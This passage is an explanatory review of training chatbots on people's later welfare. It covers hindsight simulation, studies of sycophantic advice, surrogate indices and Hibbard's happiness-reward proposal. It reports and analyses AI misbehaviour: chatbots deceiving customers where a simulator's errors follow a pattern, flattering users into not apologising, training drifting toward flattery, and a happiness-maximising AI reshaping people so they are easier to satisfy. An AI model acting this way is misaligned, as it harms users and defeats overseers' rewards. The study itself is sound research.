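The same formula shows how the method can fail. If the simulator put the chance of a fit at 60%, each sale would earn the chatbot an average of 0.2 points, while the customer would lose 0.8. A false assurance raises h, so the chatbot would again have an incentive to distort the customer's decision by giving one, even though it gains nothing by trying to distort the simulator's prediction.

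The simulator's errors are easier to exploit if they follow a pattern the chatbot can recognise. Suppose 100 machines in the catalogue don't fit, and the simulator approves each of them one time in five at random. Lying about all 100 would earn the chatbot 20 − 80 = −60 points over 100 sales, whereas honesty would earn 0. Now suppose the simulator always approves the same 20 machines, all from one manufacturer. The chatbot could gain 20 points by lying about those and telling the truth about the other 80. Williams and colleagues' chatbots similarly learned to single out gullible users. The test with the smaller simulator measured the effect of lower accuracy in general, so it doesn't show whether a chatbot would exploit a pattern like this. The retailer could look for such patterns by comparing the simulator's predictions with actual returns for each manufacturer.

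RLHS also conflicts with MONA, which keeps later outcomes out of the reward. RLHS includes them and relies on the simulator to reward only the good ones. Which method is safer depends on whether the developer trusts an overseer's judgment of each step more than a simulator's prediction of the result.

### Outcomes the rater never learns about

One of the paper's examples shows a failure that a better simulator would not fix. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot described the $950 model as the only one that qualified, and the customer bought it. The racks were adjustable, so the customer had no reason to complain in hindsight, although the purchase scored only 0.81. Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to *partial hindsight*, which doesn't reveal the other options. They also tried *oracle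 hindsight*, in which the rater gets all the outcome information, but a real customer rarely has that.

People who buy nothing may learn even less. In the study with 200 participants, non-buyers got no further information before their second rating. A chatbot trained this way could talk someone out of buying a good machine without getting a lower rating, much as the chatbot in the booking experiment talked users out of their trips.

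Slow harms raise the question of how far ahead to simulate. Liang and colleagues prove that if a simulation covers steps 0 to N, stopping there can distort the difference in value between two policies by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible benefit per step, and γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before. Suppose each step is a year, γ is 0.9 and a machine brings between 0 and 1 point of benefit a year. The whole future is then worth at most 10 points.

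| Years simulated | Largest possible error from stopping there |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 points |
| 5 | 5.9 points |
| 12 | 2.8 points |

The error shrinks exponentially as the simulation gets longer, but slowly if later years matter nearly as much as early ones. A three-year simulation misses drum bearings that fail in the fourth year. The proof also depends on the simulated years being correct, and predictions will probably be worse for the tenth year than for the first month.

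Even with a perfect simulator, average star ratings underweight rare disasters, because a rating can't go below one star. Suppose 999 customers in 1,000 give a machine five stars, and the last gives it one star after it burns down her kitchen. Its average is 4.996, so it ranks above a safe but slightly noisy machine that averages 4.9. Raters also have to imagine how a simulated outcome would feel, and people make mistakes when they do this.

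Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a simulator would not be enough for complex, multi-stage consequences, and that two people can value the same outcome differently.

### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the advice that chatbots give on questions that can't be settled by looking up a fact, such as who should apologise after an argument. They first measured how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude, Gemini and Llama families, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

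On 3,027 general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' average was 48% higher. The models were also tested on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases. On 6,560 descriptions of harmful acts, including deception and forgery, the models endorsed the acts 47% of the time.

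The paper's headline finding is that the models endorsed users 49% more often than humans did. This seems to mean percentage points, because 49 is the average of 48, 51 and 47, and a percentage increase from a rate of zero is undefined.

The technology news site The Decoder reported a case in which someone asked whether it had been all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins. The top commenter on Reddit explained that the lack of bins meant visitors should take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and regretted that the park had not provided bins.

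Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma posted on Reddit, where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and read one reply. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight rounds. In each experiment, some participants got an AI that endorsed their actions and the rest got one that disapproved. The table shows the average difference that endorsement made, on scales from 1 to 7.

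| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dilemma, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. This may be because the endorsing replies mentioned the other person less often.

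People nevertheless preferred the AI that endorsed them. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more and, in both the first experiment and the live chats, were 13% more inclined to use it again. Many described it as objective or fair. Labelling the reply as AI-written lowered their opinion of it but did not measurably reduce its influence on them. A developer that trained on ratings from the end of these chats would reward the AI that made people less willing to apologise.

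The experiments had no neutral condition, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them less so. Some participants in the live chats may have been in the right, in which case an apology was not necessarily the better outcome. The imagined dilemmas avoid this problem to the extent that the Reddit verdicts were sound. Cheng and colleagues measured participants' intentions right after the conversation, so they don't know who later made peace.

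A hindsight rating might not expose this kind of harm. Suppose a man follows the chatbot's advice not to apologise to a friend, and a month later the friend has stopped calling. If he is still convinced he was right, he may take this as further proof that the friend was unreasonable. As in the dishwasher example, he doesn't see what would have happened if he had chosen differently. The friend, who was also harmed, doesn't get to rate the chatbot.

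### Ratings with and without regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for related harms in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. The researchers call people *disempowered* to the extent that they hold false beliefs, make value judgments that don't reflect their own values, or act against those values. A single transcript rarely shows whether this has happened, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause it. For example, a chatbot might confirm a user's belief that the government is following him, rule on whether a user's partner is abusive, or script a break-up message word for word.

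An AI classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs about reality, appeared in 0.076% of them. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and in under 1% of those about software.

The ratings came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 in which users had tapped a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up than the overall average.

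When a conversation contained signs that the harm had occurred, the ratings depended on the kind of harm. The share of thumbs-up was well below average if users had acted against their own values or adopted judgments that were not theirs. Some had sent a message that the chatbot wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". But the share stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. Some of these people had acted on their beliefs by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, and most still held the beliefs.

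This comparison is between different conversations, not the same people before and after they acted. Regret was one of the signs used to classify the conversations, so the low ratings in that group are partly built in. Users also choose whether to leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and nobody knows how they would have rated a less risky reply. The result for false beliefs is harder to explain in these ways, because those users had also acted and still approved. A later rating can correct an earlier one only if the person has found out that something went wrong. Sharma, McCain and colleagues add that people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

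They also tested a reward model of the kind used to train Claude, meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, sampled 32 replies to each and used the reward model to select the best. Stronger selection barely changed the rate of disempowering replies. The reward model did not favour such replies the way users seemed to, but it did little to discourage them. The AI that graded the replies was inconsistent, and the researchers caution that the true effect may be smaller than they measured.

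The researchers suggest studying how to train on long-term outcomes instead of momentary satisfaction, and say assistants could check in with users from time to time.

### Waiting for real outcomes

Most training doesn't yet work this way. According to *Feedback by Design* (2026), RLHF still relies mainly on coarse reactions to single turns, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and comparisons of whole replies.

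Hindsight is easier to use when consequences arrive immediately. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to AI agents that act step by step. The method scores a recorded action twice, once with the information available at the time and once with the consequence added. In an online shopping task, an agent looking for a navy shirt might open a product page, and the second score would take into account the page that appeared. The page comes from the shop itself, so there is no risk of simulator error. But because it appears immediately, it can show whether the agent found a navy shirt but not whether anyone enjoyed wearing it.

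It takes much longer to find out whether personal advice was good, and people act on it. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study that follows users of personalised chatbots over time, cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. Sharma, McCain and colleagues note that this experiment and another randomised trial found no discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing.

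The retailer could combine the two kinds of hindsight by asking a sample of customers for a second rating after three months, using the answers to correct its simulator, and training the chatbot on simulated outcomes for everyone else. Within a season it would learn which machines didn't fit and which ones kept people awake. Problems with the drum bearings would take about four years to show up, and the retailer would probably have changed chatbots by then.

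## How far later happiness can be predicted from present signals

A rating that arrives three months after the chat is too late for most training runs. The retailer would rather know on the day of the chat how the customer will be doing in six months. It could ask her to predict this, or collect many early signals and use past customers' records to work out what usually follows them.

### Asking people how they will feel

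Psychologists call a prediction of one's own feelings an *affective forecast*. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) review studies in which people overestimated how much events would affect them, an error known as the *impact bias*. For example, people expected to be unhappier two months after a break-up than they were, and college teachers made the same error about how they would feel five years after being denied tenure.

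*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) argues that people mispredict their feelings after bad events because they are generally unaware of their "psychological immune system", the mental processes that soften a blow, and so leave it out of their forecasts. *Using emotion to guide decisions* describes two causes of error that also apply to good events. People picture the most striking part of a holiday, such as the sunset over the beach, and forget the sunburn. They also fail to foresee how quickly they will get used to things. A customer who pays $300 extra for a near-silent washing machine may imagine the quiet kitchen without realizing that she will stop noticing it by the following month.

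People can make large errors in predicting their own feelings even a week ahead. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, asked 209 adults in Australia to predict their feelings for the coming week on scales from 0 to 100. Participants were then prompted on their phones nine times a day to report how they felt, and at the end of the week they recalled how they had felt.

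| | Negative feelings | Positive feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for the week | 39.7 | 46.7 |
| Remembered at the end of the week | 31.6 | 48.9 |
| Average of ratings in the moment | 23.7 | 43.4 |

Participants expected two-thirds more negative feeling than they reported in the moment. Their forecasts for the next day were closer, off by about 6 points for negative feelings and 3 for positive ones. In a second study, 69 people predicted each morning how the event they were least looking forward to would make them feel. They overestimated their negative feelings by only 0.16 points on a five-point scale.

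Training depends on differences between replies, so an error that raises every forecast equally does no harm. But people do need to tell better from worse, and Moeck and colleagues found them fairly reliable at this. When people predicted that the next day would be 10 points more unpleasant than usual, it was on average 2.5 points more unpleasant, so they got the direction right but exaggerated the size. However, these forecasts covered a day or a week, and the retailer needs one for six months.

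Researchers dispute how badly people predict their own feelings. In 2012, Levine, Lench, Kaplan and Safer pooled earlier studies and argued that people overestimate how long their feelings will last, but overestimate their initial strength less than psychologists had thought. Wilson and Gilbert objected in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out contrary studies and miscoded others. Levine and her colleagues replied that their result survived the proposed corrections. Part of the disagreement is about what to ask people. *Using emotion to guide decisions* reports that people forecast their feelings *about an event* more accurately than how they will feel *in general*. The customer's welfare depends mostly on how she feels in general, and she may wrongly expect that owning her machine will make her happier even if she correctly predicts that she will be pleased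 with it whenever she thinks about it.

### Two true answers to one question

The table also shows that participants remembered more negative feeling than they had reported during the week, so even someone who knows how the week went can give two different honest answers about how it felt.

Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman (2003), in *Memories of colonoscopy*, showed that deliberately changing a procedure can make patients' later ratings of it diverge from the pain they felt at the time. They studied 682 patients having a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible tube. For a randomly chosen half, the doctor left the tip of the tube in place for up to three minutes before removing it. This was uncomfortable, but less so than the rest of the procedure. Patients reported their pain every minute on a scale from 0 to 10, and rated the whole experience once the sedatives had worn off.

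The extra minutes only added discomfort. Yet patients who had them rated the total discomfort at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 4.9 for the others, and fewer ranked the procedure as the worst on a list of unpleasant experiences (8.3% against 14%). Remembered discomfort correlated with the average pain (0.56) and the pain at the worst moment (0.44), but hardly at all with how long the procedure lasted (0.10).

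Suppose a patient has 26 minutes of pain at level 4, a total of 104. Two more minutes at level 1.5 raise the total to 107 but leave the patient with a better memory of the procedure. Adding those minutes makes sense to someone who cares about the memory, but not to someone who wants to minimise suffering as people live through it. The memory matters in practice because it can affect what people do next. Over about five years, 53% of the patients given the longer procedure came back for another, compared with 48% of the rest. That gap could be due to chance, although it became statistically significant once Redelmeier and colleagues adjusted for patients' medical history and findings.

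A developer therefore has to choose between predicting remembered and experienced happiness before it can assess how accurate its predictions are. If it chooses remembered happiness, a chatbot could earn reward by ending an hour of muddled advice with a charming goodbye, which the customer might remember for months. Experienced happiness is harder to distort this way, but measuring it means interrupting people nine times a day.

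### Learning from earlier customers

Instead of asking for a forecast, the retailer can calculate one. Medical researchers have long used *surrogates*, early measurements that stand in for slow outcomes, such as blood pressure for strokes. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict criterion for a good one. Let A be the treatment, S the early signals, X what was known about the person beforehand and Y the later outcome. Then S is a valid surrogate if

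Y is independent of A, given S and X.

In other words, once the retailer knows a customer's early signals and background, also knowing which chatbot she used would not help it predict her later welfare. Any effect the chatbot has on her welfare must show up in the signals first.

A single star rating is unlikely to meet this standard. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang therefore proposed combining many signals into a *surrogate index*. For the retailer, the method would work like this:

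1. Take past customers whose wellbeing six months later is known, and fit a formula that predicts it from their early signals, such as the star rating, a returned machine, a call to the helpline and a two-week survey.
2. Assign new customers at random to the old chatbot or a new one.
3. Collect their early signals and put these into the formula.
4. Subtract the average prediction for the old chatbot from the average for the new one.

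The difference is the forecast effect on welfare, available after two weeks instead of six months. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the assumptions behind this forecast: assignment to the chatbots is as good as random, Prentice's criterion holds, and the signals mean the same for new customers as for past ones. Adding signals makes the criterion more believable, because fewer effects can bypass all of them. But as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out, it does not remove hidden common causes of the signals and later welfare. For example, someone with plenty of free time may chat more this week and feel better in six months even if the chatting didn't help.

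The method has done well in commercial tests. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 experiments at Netflix with 1,098 test groups. Conclusions from an index based on 14 days of data agreed about 95% of the time with those from effects measured on day 63. This rate somewhat overstates how well the index works, because if only 5% of changes had a real benefit, an index that never detected any would also agree 95% of the time. A harder test is whether the index would have picked out the changes that proved good on day 63, and Zhang and colleagues give figures of 79% and 65% for the share it would have found.

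*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) tested an index that combines early signals against 18 months of actual revenue. After the first month of data, the index's estimates of the average effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. Using only revenue from the first one to six months to choose which customers to target did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, so it mattered how early signals were combined.

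Both tests predicted something the company already recorded. In the Netflix study, the signal was an early reading of the same quantity. There is no such early reading for a customer's welfare, and past customers' records rarely include their welfare.

### A forecast of +0.3 and an effect of −0.2

Suppose the retailer uses satisfaction as its only early signal. In past data, each extra point of satisfaction goes with 0.3 more points of welfare six months later. The retailer then tries a chatbot that flatters customers, and satisfaction rises by 1 point. It therefore forecasts a welfare gain of 0.3 points.

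But flattery also makes customers trust the chatbot's word over their own tape measure. This costs them 0.5 points of welfare and has no effect on how satisfied they feel after the chat. The true effect is

0.3 × 1 − 0.5 = −0.2.

Statisticians call such a reversal the *surrogate paradox*. The formula may have been right for every earlier customer, but it fails now because flattery affects welfare in a way that bypasses the signal. Prentice's criterion rules out such effects. The true effect would be worse if part of the 0.3 arose because cheerful people tend both to rate generously and to feel well later. If satisfaction itself accounted for only 0.1 of the 0.3, the true effect would be −0.4.

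Recording whether customers measured the gap in their kitchen could correct the forecast, but only if enough past customers skipped measuring for the formula to estimate how much this lowers later happiness. Records from an honest chatbot may contain few such cases.

A retailer that tests one new chatbot might run into this problem. Training on the forecast makes it much more likely, because training samples a huge number of replies and reinforces the kinds that score highest. Suppose 10% of the starting model's replies are flattering, with the effects just described. The other 90% are sound advice, which raises satisfaction by half a point and does no hidden harm, so its forecast and true effect are both +0.15. The formula for the best KL-penalised policy then gives these results.

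| β | Flattering replies | Forecast welfare gain | True welfare gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.25 | −0.09 |
| 0.02 | 99.5% | 0.30 | −0.20 |

Predicted happiness rises at every step while the customers end up worse off. Flattery scores higher than sound advice that pleases customers less, because the forecast leaves out the harm flattery does. The same is true of anything else that pleases customers but does them hidden harm. Simulated hindsight can have the same problem if the simulator's errors follow a pattern.

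The Netflix tests did not put the index under this kind of pressure, because nobody had trained an algorithm to find changes that raised it. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which collects the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, includes an example of what can happen when someone does target the signal. One expert described a team finding that people who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60. The team could then send everyone a notification every seven days. This would raise activity on day 7, but the increase would be little evidence of activity on day 60.

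The same experts thought that outright reversals are rare in ordinary product tests and overrepresented in published work because they make interesting reading. Microsoft once searched its experiments for a significant effect that later became significant in the opposite direction and found none. This is reassuring about routine changes, though the outcomes were commercial and most of the experts work for the platforms. The experts also named cases where reversals are more common, including changes to content quality, and flattery is such a change.

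### Four weeks with ChatGPT

To build an index for welfare, a developer would need studies that follow chatbot users for months. The best-known trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), lasted 28 days. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab jointly ran the trial, which asked people in the United States to talk to ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive, "engaging" voice, and to discuss set personal topics, set impersonal topics or anything they liked.

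The researchers measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being without it) and problematic use (compulsive use that disrupts life). The table gives differences at the end of the study, in points on each scale, adjusted for participants' starting scores. The comparisons of voices and topics also adjust for daily time with the chatbot.

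| Comparison | Loneliness (1–4) | Contact with people (0–5) | Emotional dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More daily use (by one standard deviation) | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | No clear difference | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | No clear difference | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal topics instead of free choice | +0.03 | No clear difference | −0.06 | −0.03 |

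All of these effects are small, and the row on daily use shows only a correlation. Nobody assigned people to chat for longer, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. The advantages of the voices also disappeared among heavy users, and those who used the neutral voice had less human contact and more problematic use than those who used text.

Across all participants, loneliness and contact with people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues caution that holidays or the season could explain these changes, because every group used a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) raises the same objection. The trial by Fang and colleagues can compare one kind of chatbot with another, but it cannot show whether people would have been better off without any.

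The trial also offers a rough check of Prentice's criterion. Suppose a developer used minutes of use to predict loneliness. People with the engaging voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with the chatbot, compared with 4.4 for people with text, and heavier users were lonelier, so the developer would have predicted more loneliness with the engaging voice. But at equal minutes, the engaging voice went with slightly *less* loneliness than text. If the voice affected loneliness only through minutes of use, there would have been no difference. The index would therefore have missed a small benefit, rather than a harm as in the flattery example. The check is imperfect because holding minutes constant can distort the comparison when the voice influences how long people talk.

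The results cover the 981 people who completed the study, 39% of the 2,539 who enrolled. The researchers excluded people who skipped three days in a row, sent very few messages or returned surveys late. If loneliness fell by 0.02 points among those who remained but rose by 0.05 among those who did not, it would have risen by about 0.02 across everyone who enrolled. Dependence was first measured after a week of use, so any dependence that formed during that week counts as part of the starting point.

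These effects are small and uncertain, and the two randomised trials of AI advice found no lasting benefit, so there is little evidence from which to build a surrogate index.

### Delay, noise and one reply among thousands

Even a perfect survey of welfare would be a slow reward signal. Sigerson and colleagues say that most platforms' experiments last between three days and three months. A change in how a social media site ranks posts can take about a month to have half of its eventual effect on daily use, and its effect on welfare may take longer. If the remaining effect on use shrinks by the same proportion each day, a seven-day test captures about 15% of the total.

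Noise is a bigger obstacle. People's loneliness varies for reasons that have nothing to do with chatbots, and at the start of the ChatGPT trial its standard deviation was 0.77 points. A standard rule says that an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups needs about

16 × (standard deviation)² / d²

people in each. For a difference of 0.02 points, that is about 24,000 people per group. Adjusting for each person's starting score helps a good deal. If it removed three-quarters of the variation, 6,000 would be enough. A large company could manage this.

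It could not do the same for a single reply. Someone who reads ten replies a day for six months has read about 1,800. If those replies contribute equally to a total effect of 0.02 points, each contributes about 0.00001. By the same rule, detecting the effect of one reply would take 77 billion people in each group, many times the world's population. A developer can therefore find out whether a *version* of its chatbot leaves people lonelier, but training needs a score for each reply. The index supplies one by relying on early signals, which brings back the risk of the surrogate paradox. Its forecasts can also look more certain than they are because, as Sigerson and colleagues note, the usual margins of error for an index built from past records don't account for hidden common causes.

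Linking conversations to later welfare also means storing both under the same identity. Participants in the ChatGPT trial explicitly consented to this, and OpenAI removed personal details from their messages and recordings before passing them to MIT. If a company asked all its customers for the same permission, only some would agree, and those who had told the chatbot about a divorce or a debt might be the most likely to refuse.

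### Keeping some customers on the old chatbot

A *long-term holdout* avoids several of these problems. When the retailer releases a new chatbot, it keeps a randomly chosen group of customers on the old one for six months or more, then surveys both groups. The survey has to include customers who stopped using the chatbot, or it will repeat the drop-out problem. The retailer doesn't need to read anyone's conversations or attribute the outcome to particular replies, because the comparison requires only each customer's survey answers and which version they had.

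The holdout shows the retailer whether the new version left people better or worse off on average than the old one, which ratings can't show. It also tests the index. If the index had predicted +0.3 and the survey measured −0.2, the retailer would know not to train on that index, but would still have to work out that flattery was the cause. Sigerson and colleagues report that even a few long experiments are very useful for checking an index. Building one from experiments alone takes many more, at least one for each signal it contains.

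Even if two randomly assigned groups of customers are treated identically, one will happen to contain more contented people and will score higher on both early satisfaction and later welfare. Across many experiments with weak effects, these chance differences make the early signal look like a good predictor even if it predicts nothing. One remedy is to split each experiment in half at random, then measure the early signal in one half and the later outcome in the other. The true effects are the same in both halves, but the chance differences are unrelated.

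To run a holdout, a company has to maintain the old chatbot, and the customers kept on it miss real improvements. If the company keeps updating the new version, the result also becomes harder to interpret because it reflects the whole series of updates. Companies tend to end experiments early when the first results are very good or very bad, so they know least about how the most dramatic changes turn out.

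One of the cases Sigerson and colleagues collect is a holdout experiment at Facebook, which ranked posts for a random group of users with fewer of its usual quality checks. Switching off the checks against clickbait and pages built to carry advertising made the most difference. After a month, these users were more active than others by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active.

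## Making lasting human happiness itself the reward

Delay, noise and missing survey answers make later happiness hard to measure. If a machine could tell how happy each person was and accurately forecast how happy they would be in ten years, developers could drop ratings and use lasting happiness as the reward. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed something close to this in 2001 and published a note in 2012 explaining what was wrong with it.

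### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, was thinking about machines far more capable than people. He rejected fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because rules are ambiguous, and he pictured a superintelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. He wanted machines whose own motives favoured people, and he suggested building them in stages:

1. Simple machines learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language.
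2. Engineers build the result into more capable machines as their reward, so that human happiness reinforces behaviour and unhappiness discourages it.
3. These machines learn to predict future happiness, and the predictions also serve as rewards.

The machines would get no reward for serving their own interests.

Hibbard saw early on that maximising average happiness would be dangerous. If three people's happiness is 8, 8 and 2 out of 10, the average is 6, but it rises to 8 if the third person dies and is no longer counted. His model was a mother who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it.

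Hibbard's 2004 paper *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* made this more precise. He suggested weighting unhappiness more heavily than happiness and continuing to count people after death, at the lowest possible value. In the example, the third person's death would then lower the average to 5.3. As a side effect, the machine could never gain by letting a suffering patient die, even if she wanted to die. He also gave long-term happiness a heavy weight, so a drug that made someone happy for an afternoon and miserable for a decade would reduce the reward. The machines would keep relearning how to recognize happiness, guided by whether people agreed with their judgments.

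In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, Hibbard (2008) replaced happiness with expressions of long-term life satisfaction. He argued that this respects freedom better than a complex formula for wellbeing, because each person decides what counts as a good life.

### Smiles and smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at the Singularity Institute, objected that examples of happy people don't settle which concept a machine learns from them. His essay *Magical Categories* supports this with a count of possible concepts. There are 2^65,536 possible black-and-white images of 256 by 256 pixels, and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles.

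The same count is easier to follow for black-and-white images of 2 by 2 pixels. There are 16 of these and 2^16, or 65,536, ways to sort them into two groups. If a teacher labels 12 images, each of the other four could belong to either group, so 2^4 = 16 ways of sorting still agree with every label. The labels are not enough to identify which one the teacher meant, so the machine's choice among them depends on how it generalises.

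Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story that he says may not be true. Army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, and it did perfectly on photos they had held back. It then failed the army's own tests. The researchers had photographed tanks on cloudy days and empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather instead of the tanks. Similarly, a machine trained on smiling people would never have seen a smiley face the size of a molecule, and might count it as a smile.

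Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about this for years. In a mailing-list exchange in May 2003, Yudkowsky said that a euphoria drug or vast numbers of "tiny little micromachined mannequins" could satisfy Hibbard's reward. He said the machine would seem to work well until it became powerful enough to replace people with the mannequins. Hibbard replied that any intelligent machine would learn that long-term happiness includes family, friends, freedom and enough to eat, and would associate drug addiction with unhappiness. He added that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that this had never led him to consider drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

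In 2006, Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that asked whether Hibbard's AI would fill the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this scenario contradictory because it assumed a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but "so unintelligent that it cannot distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face". In a message that June, he also complained that Yudkowsky was criticising the 2001 version of his proposal and ignoring the 2004 revision.

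*Magical Categories* answers that a program can easily tell two images apart by comparing their pixels, but the images alone don't determine whether both count as what people wanted. A machine could know every difference between a smiley face and a person and still receive the same reward for each.

Hibbard was right that a highly capable machine would be unlikely to confuse the two by accident. But knowing the difference doesn't automatically change what the machine is rewarded for. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the chatbot that learned to encourage drug use could still state the principle against it, but training had rewarded it for something else. This example is small and artificial, and nobody can run the experiment on a galactic scale. Hibbard's example of his wife has a similar weakness. He would reject the doll because he cares about her as well as the sound of her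 voice, but the dispute is about whether a machine rewarded for the sound would come to care about the person.

The 2004 revision partly closes this gap, because people could correct the machine's concept of happiness as it changed. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then have a reason to manufacture things that resembled people expressing agreement. He also argued that even a perfect concept of a human smile would not be enough, because the machine could fix people's faces in permanent smiles.

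### The error Hibbard acknowledged

In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) still rejected the smiley-face argument but admitted a different mistake. An AI rewarded for people's long-term satisfaction would modify them to be easier to satisfy.

This problem remains even if the AI understands happiness perfectly. Suppose a customer would rate her life 0.8 out of 1 with a quiet washing machine and 0.3 with a noisy one. A powerful AI could find her a quiet machine, or it could change her so that she was content with a noisy one and rated her life 0.95. Her contentment would be real and lasting, so the AI would get more reward for changing her than for finding the quiet machine.

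Hibbard's emphasis on the long term makes this worse. Suppose that changing her subtracts 1 point of happiness in the first year and adds 0.1 points in every later year. The change brings a net loss of 0.6 points over the first five years but a net gain of 3.9 over the first fifty. The same weighting that rules out a euphoric drug therefore favours a permanent change to her personality. An AI rewarded for lifelong satisfaction could gain from that change for decades, whereas a chatbot that lowers a customer's expectations at the start of a chat can gain one star.

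Hibbard describes his mistake as an instance of a general problem with reinforcement learning. He credits Marcus Hutter, who discussed the problem in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, and Daniel Dewey. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Dewey argues that a reinforcement-learning agent's goal is to maximise expected reward, whatever its designers meant the reward to stand for. If the agent can get more reward by changing the source of the reward, it has an incentive to do so, and in Hibbard's proposal that source is people.

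Dewey proposed *value learners*, which start out unsure what they should maximise and treat experience as evidence about it. "Utility" here means how good an outcome is, and a utility function u assigns a number to each possible future. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, the agent weighs futures by how likely its action makes them and utility functions by how likely they would seem in each future. In symbols,

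value of an action = Σ P(future | action) × Σ P(u | future) × u(future),

where the outer sum covers all possible futures and the inner one all utility functions under consideration.

The term P(u | future) can cause trouble, because the agent's actions may affect the evidence it later sees. Suppose a chatbot is unsure whether a customer cares more about price or quiet, and the shop has only cheap, noisy machines. The chatbot might ask a leading question that gets her to say price matters most. If it took her answer at face value, it could then satisfy the preference it had just produced. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) works out when some types of agents have this problem and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a related approach, in which agents use the reward they receive as evidence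 about the true utility function instead of trying to maximise it, and allow for the possibility that the observed reward is misleading.

### Judging the future by present values

Hibbard had already worked on agents that deceive themselves by tampering with their own observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defined an agent's goal in terms of its learned model of the world, so that the agent would gain nothing by blocking its own camera. But this does not protect people from an agent that changes them, because the change is real and the model correctly includes it.

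His replacement for the 2001 proposal, *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), divides the work between two agents. One learns about the world, including what each person values, but takes no action beyond reporting what it has learned. Many separate AI assistants of roughly human ability talk to people while it observes. The second agent acts, using what the first has learned. It evaluates a possible future as follows:

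1. It takes a fixed list of the people alive when it started.
2. For each person, it uses a model of her *as she was at the start*. The modelled person explores a simulation of the future and rates it from 0 to 1.
3. It adjusts the ratings so that improvements for people with low ratings count for more, and averages them.

Writing u_start for a person's rating by her original values and N for the number of people on the list, the value of a future z is

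V(z) = (1/N) × Σ f(u_start(z)).

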